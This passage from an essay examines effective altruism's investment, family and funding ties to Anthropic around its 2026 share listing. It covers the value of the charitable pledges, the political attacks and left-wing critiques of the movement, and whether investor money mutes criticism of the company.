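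FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison for an $8 billion fraud. In 2024, the managers of the bankrupt company sold its stake in Anthropic, about 8%, in two sales. These raised about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a reported price of $884 million, but that covers only the first and larger sale. At Anthropic's current value of about $1.5 trillion, an 8% stake would be worth $120 billion, although later investment would have diluted it.

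Tallinn describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. Prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his refusal to invest would hardly slow them down. He donates more when he is richer. And he thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares would be worth most.

The first reason is the weakest, because investors who think this way are part of why founders find money easily. Tallinn accepts that the criticism is fair if his choice is treated as a policy that other worried investors might share. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or add to the danger. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn had some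 of the same doubts about signalling approval, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He thinks Anthropic's founders wanted investors like him so that ordinary venture capitalists would have less influence.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This dealt with part of Dai's worry, because they can no longer get rich from the shares. But the charities they support can still gain from the shares unless the nonprofit sells them.

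### What the share listing could bring

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the charitable promises attached to the listing. The table values these promises at the offering price, using *TechCrunch*'s estimates for the employees' part.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
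| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $46 billion | Tied to the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Mostly from autumn 2027, if they keep to it |

Anthropic's donation match makes giving unusually attractive. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, so a pledge of $1 million becomes $4 million. Before the listing, Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that outside shareholders bear part of the cost.

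The total of about $248 billion is some 30 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. But the largest promise, from Anthropic's founders, is also the least certain. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money or when. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price. Less than a month later the pledge was worth $112 billion, and its value could fall as quickly.

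Nobody knows how much will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Anthropic has promised $50 million to a San Francisco foundation, which has started by supporting groups such as a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. However, Pollard quotes Kaplan recalling that he and Amodei shared a car when both were students and discussed how to investigate which charitable causes "could do the most good". If just a tenth of the founders' pledge went to the movement's causes, it would exceed everything Coefficient Giving has directed so far.

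Charities are already preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has stocked up on mobile phones so that it can pay more people. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, to $1 billion because it expected more money for such work. GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that rate $1 billion would save about 200,000 lives.

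### Family, friends and a label

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, in November 2025. He had joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and led its research on how AI might transform the world. He showed his farewell essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

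Anthropic's leaders nevertheless distance themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, called it "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei says he isn't a member, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

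These denials are consistent with the facts about money and marriage, because having effective altruists as friends, relatives and investors doesn't make someone an effective altruist. But they are also convenient, since FTX had made the label embarrassing by 2023 and it became a political liability in 2026. Torres's claim that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" goes too far for a company with 5,300 employees, but a reader who relied only on the founders' statements would underestimate the connection. Amodei advised the movement's largest foundation, and the idea he discussed with Kaplan in the car is very close to the definition of effective altruism.

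### Two opposite accusations

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. His essay appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

The terms of the share listing give some support to his worry. Because Anthropic and its staff have promised shares rather than cash, each one-dollar fall in the share price lowers the total in the table by about $3 billion. A law that halved the price would cost charities more than $120 billion on paper. The Public Benefit Fund may also receive another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half. A charity hoping for some of this money would therefore gain from Anthropic's growth, even if its researchers thought that growth was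 dangerous.

The Trump administration sees effective altruism as an enemy of the AI industry. After Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said groups linked to the movement belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy online.

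Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser outside the White House staff that was circulating in the White House. He accused the effective altruism movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "shrimp over families". Under the title "The Anthropic knot", he set out many of the same personal ties that worry critics who think the movement is too friendly to Anthropic.

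The administration is right that people linked to the movement fund work on AI safety and policy, and that Anthropic spends money on politics, including $40 million in gifts to Public First Action so far this year. But this funding doesn't make their warnings false. The administration has its own interests too. Forlini reports that it worries about losing ground to China and about a slowdown bringing down the stock market.

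The remark about shrimp at least reflects a disagreement about values. Some effective altruists do fund animal welfare, and most think a foreigner's life matters as much as an American's. Voters may reject that view, but it doesn't affect whether an AI system can escape human control.

Williams thinks effective altruists are too close to the AI companies to stop them, while the administration thinks they are trying hard to stop them. Neither description fits the whole movement. Some members want it to stop being friendly to the industry and instead attach a heavy moral stigma to AI companies and the people who work for them. Others think that leaving the most powerful models to people who don't worry about the risks would be worse than slightly speeding up the race. People in both groups give to the same charities and attend the same conferences. A critic can find plenty of evidence for either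 accusation by choosing which members to quote.

Someone who believes both accusations could say the movement wants rules that would slow everyone except Anthropic, which repeats the charge of regulatory capture.

### Can giving clean up the gains?

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, fears what the effective altruism movement will do with the money from Anthropic. Torres begins with Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill encouraged over lunch in 2012 to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job to donate more. MacAskill had written that this could include working for "immoral organizations". Torres argues that a movement that judges actions by their total effects will excuse almost any way of making money. Torres also accuses its leaders of exaggerating their modesty and Bankman-Fried's, and points to a mansion in Oxfordshire that the movement's umbrella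 organisation bought for $18.5 million.

The FTX fraud did enormous damage, and the movement's leaders had helped make Bankman-Fried respectable. But earning to give doesn't require fraud, and in 2017, before FTX existed, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that taking a seriously harmful job to do more good elsewhere is nearly always a mistake. Bankman-Fried ignored that advice. People who work on dangerous AI at Anthropic and plan to donate their shares may be ignoring it too, unless they are right that their work makes the world safer.

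Scharpf (2026) makes a similar complaint in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. She is an economist who founded a business in Rwanda that makes affordable menstrual pads from banana fibre. She objects that effective altruists took credit for ideas that development economists had worked out years before. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won a Nobel Prize in 2019 for using randomised trials to find out which programmes help poor people. Scharpf is right about where the evidence came from, but if anything, that is a reason to expect the donations to work.

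Her moral argument, which doesn't depend on who invented what, is that promising to give away billions doesn't excuse reckless greed, and Anthropic itself warned investors in a filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) makes the related criticism that rich people in Silicon Valley took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

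Donations are a poor excuse for raising the risk of human extinction. At $5,000 per life, $112 billion would save about 22 million people, although nobody could really spend that much at that price. Those lives equal 0.28% of everyone alive, so someone who only added up lives could think the gift made up for raising the extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Most people would find this outrageous, because the eight billion people exposed to the risk never agreed to the trade.

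However, Anthropic's founders defend the company with the race argument, not by pointing to their donations. If that argument is sound, their gains don't need laundering, and if it fails, giving the money away is still better than keeping it. The accusation of laundering makes most sense as a warning to journalists, charities and politicians, who may go easier on a company that is about to give away a fortune.

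Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) adds that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It notes that Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, recently hired Ellison, who was convicted for her part in the FTX fraud. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. That spending reaches people outside the movement, such as families in Malawi who receive bed nets. Jacobin and Robinson could both be right if spending on the movement itself is growing from a low base.

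### Who has criticised Anthropic?

Some organisations funded by Anthropic's investors are willing to attack the company, which suggests that the investors have not bought the movement's silence. Soares's institute has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and large gifts from Tallinn, yet he accused Anthropic of failing its ideals. He published that criticism on LessWrong, which Tallinn has also helped to fund. Open Philanthropy supported the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023, after Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The centre publishes AI Frontiers, the magazine that printed the essays by Hendrycks and Williams.

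Parker Thayer, a researcher who opposes the movement, examined who had spread Coxon's resignation posts in their first minutes online. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Thayer traced many of the accounts to networks funded by Coefficient Giving and by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn supports. Thayer interpreted this as a public relations campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. But Coxon had accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so the accounts were spreading an attack on a company their funders had invested in. If the investors wanted to protect Anthropic's reputation, they had very little control over the people they funded.

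These cases show that some people in the movement are willing to criticise Anthropic, but they are less useful for judging quieter effects. Soares's institute received its last large grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so it had less to lose than a group waiting for a renewal. A funder also doesn't need to punish critics if it mostly chooses organisations that already agree with it. One newcomer to the field reported hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to argue publicly for safety policies that might hurt Anthropic. This is hearsay, but people who did keep quiet would leave little other evidence.

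A better test would compare the grants that organisations received before and after they criticised Anthropic, and look at which policies they supported. The policies matter because support for a ban on superintelligence would threaten the value of a funder's Anthropic shares, while scolding the company for a broken promise would do them little harm. Soares's institute supports a ban, but it would be more informative to know how many groups that depend on Anthropic's investors support one.

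The problem may get worse when employees start giving. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. A charity would be less likely to lose its funding by offending donors if the money came from thousands of employees deciding separately rather than one billionaire, but nearly all of it would still come from the same shares. Charities can reduce the conflict by selling donated shares as soon as they get them. Donors can help by pledging several years of funding in advance and not withdrawing it over criticism.

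Individuals can take precautions too. One early Anthropic employee wrote down what would make them resign and decided not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Few charities have said publicly what they would do if speaking out against Anthropic cost them their largest gift.
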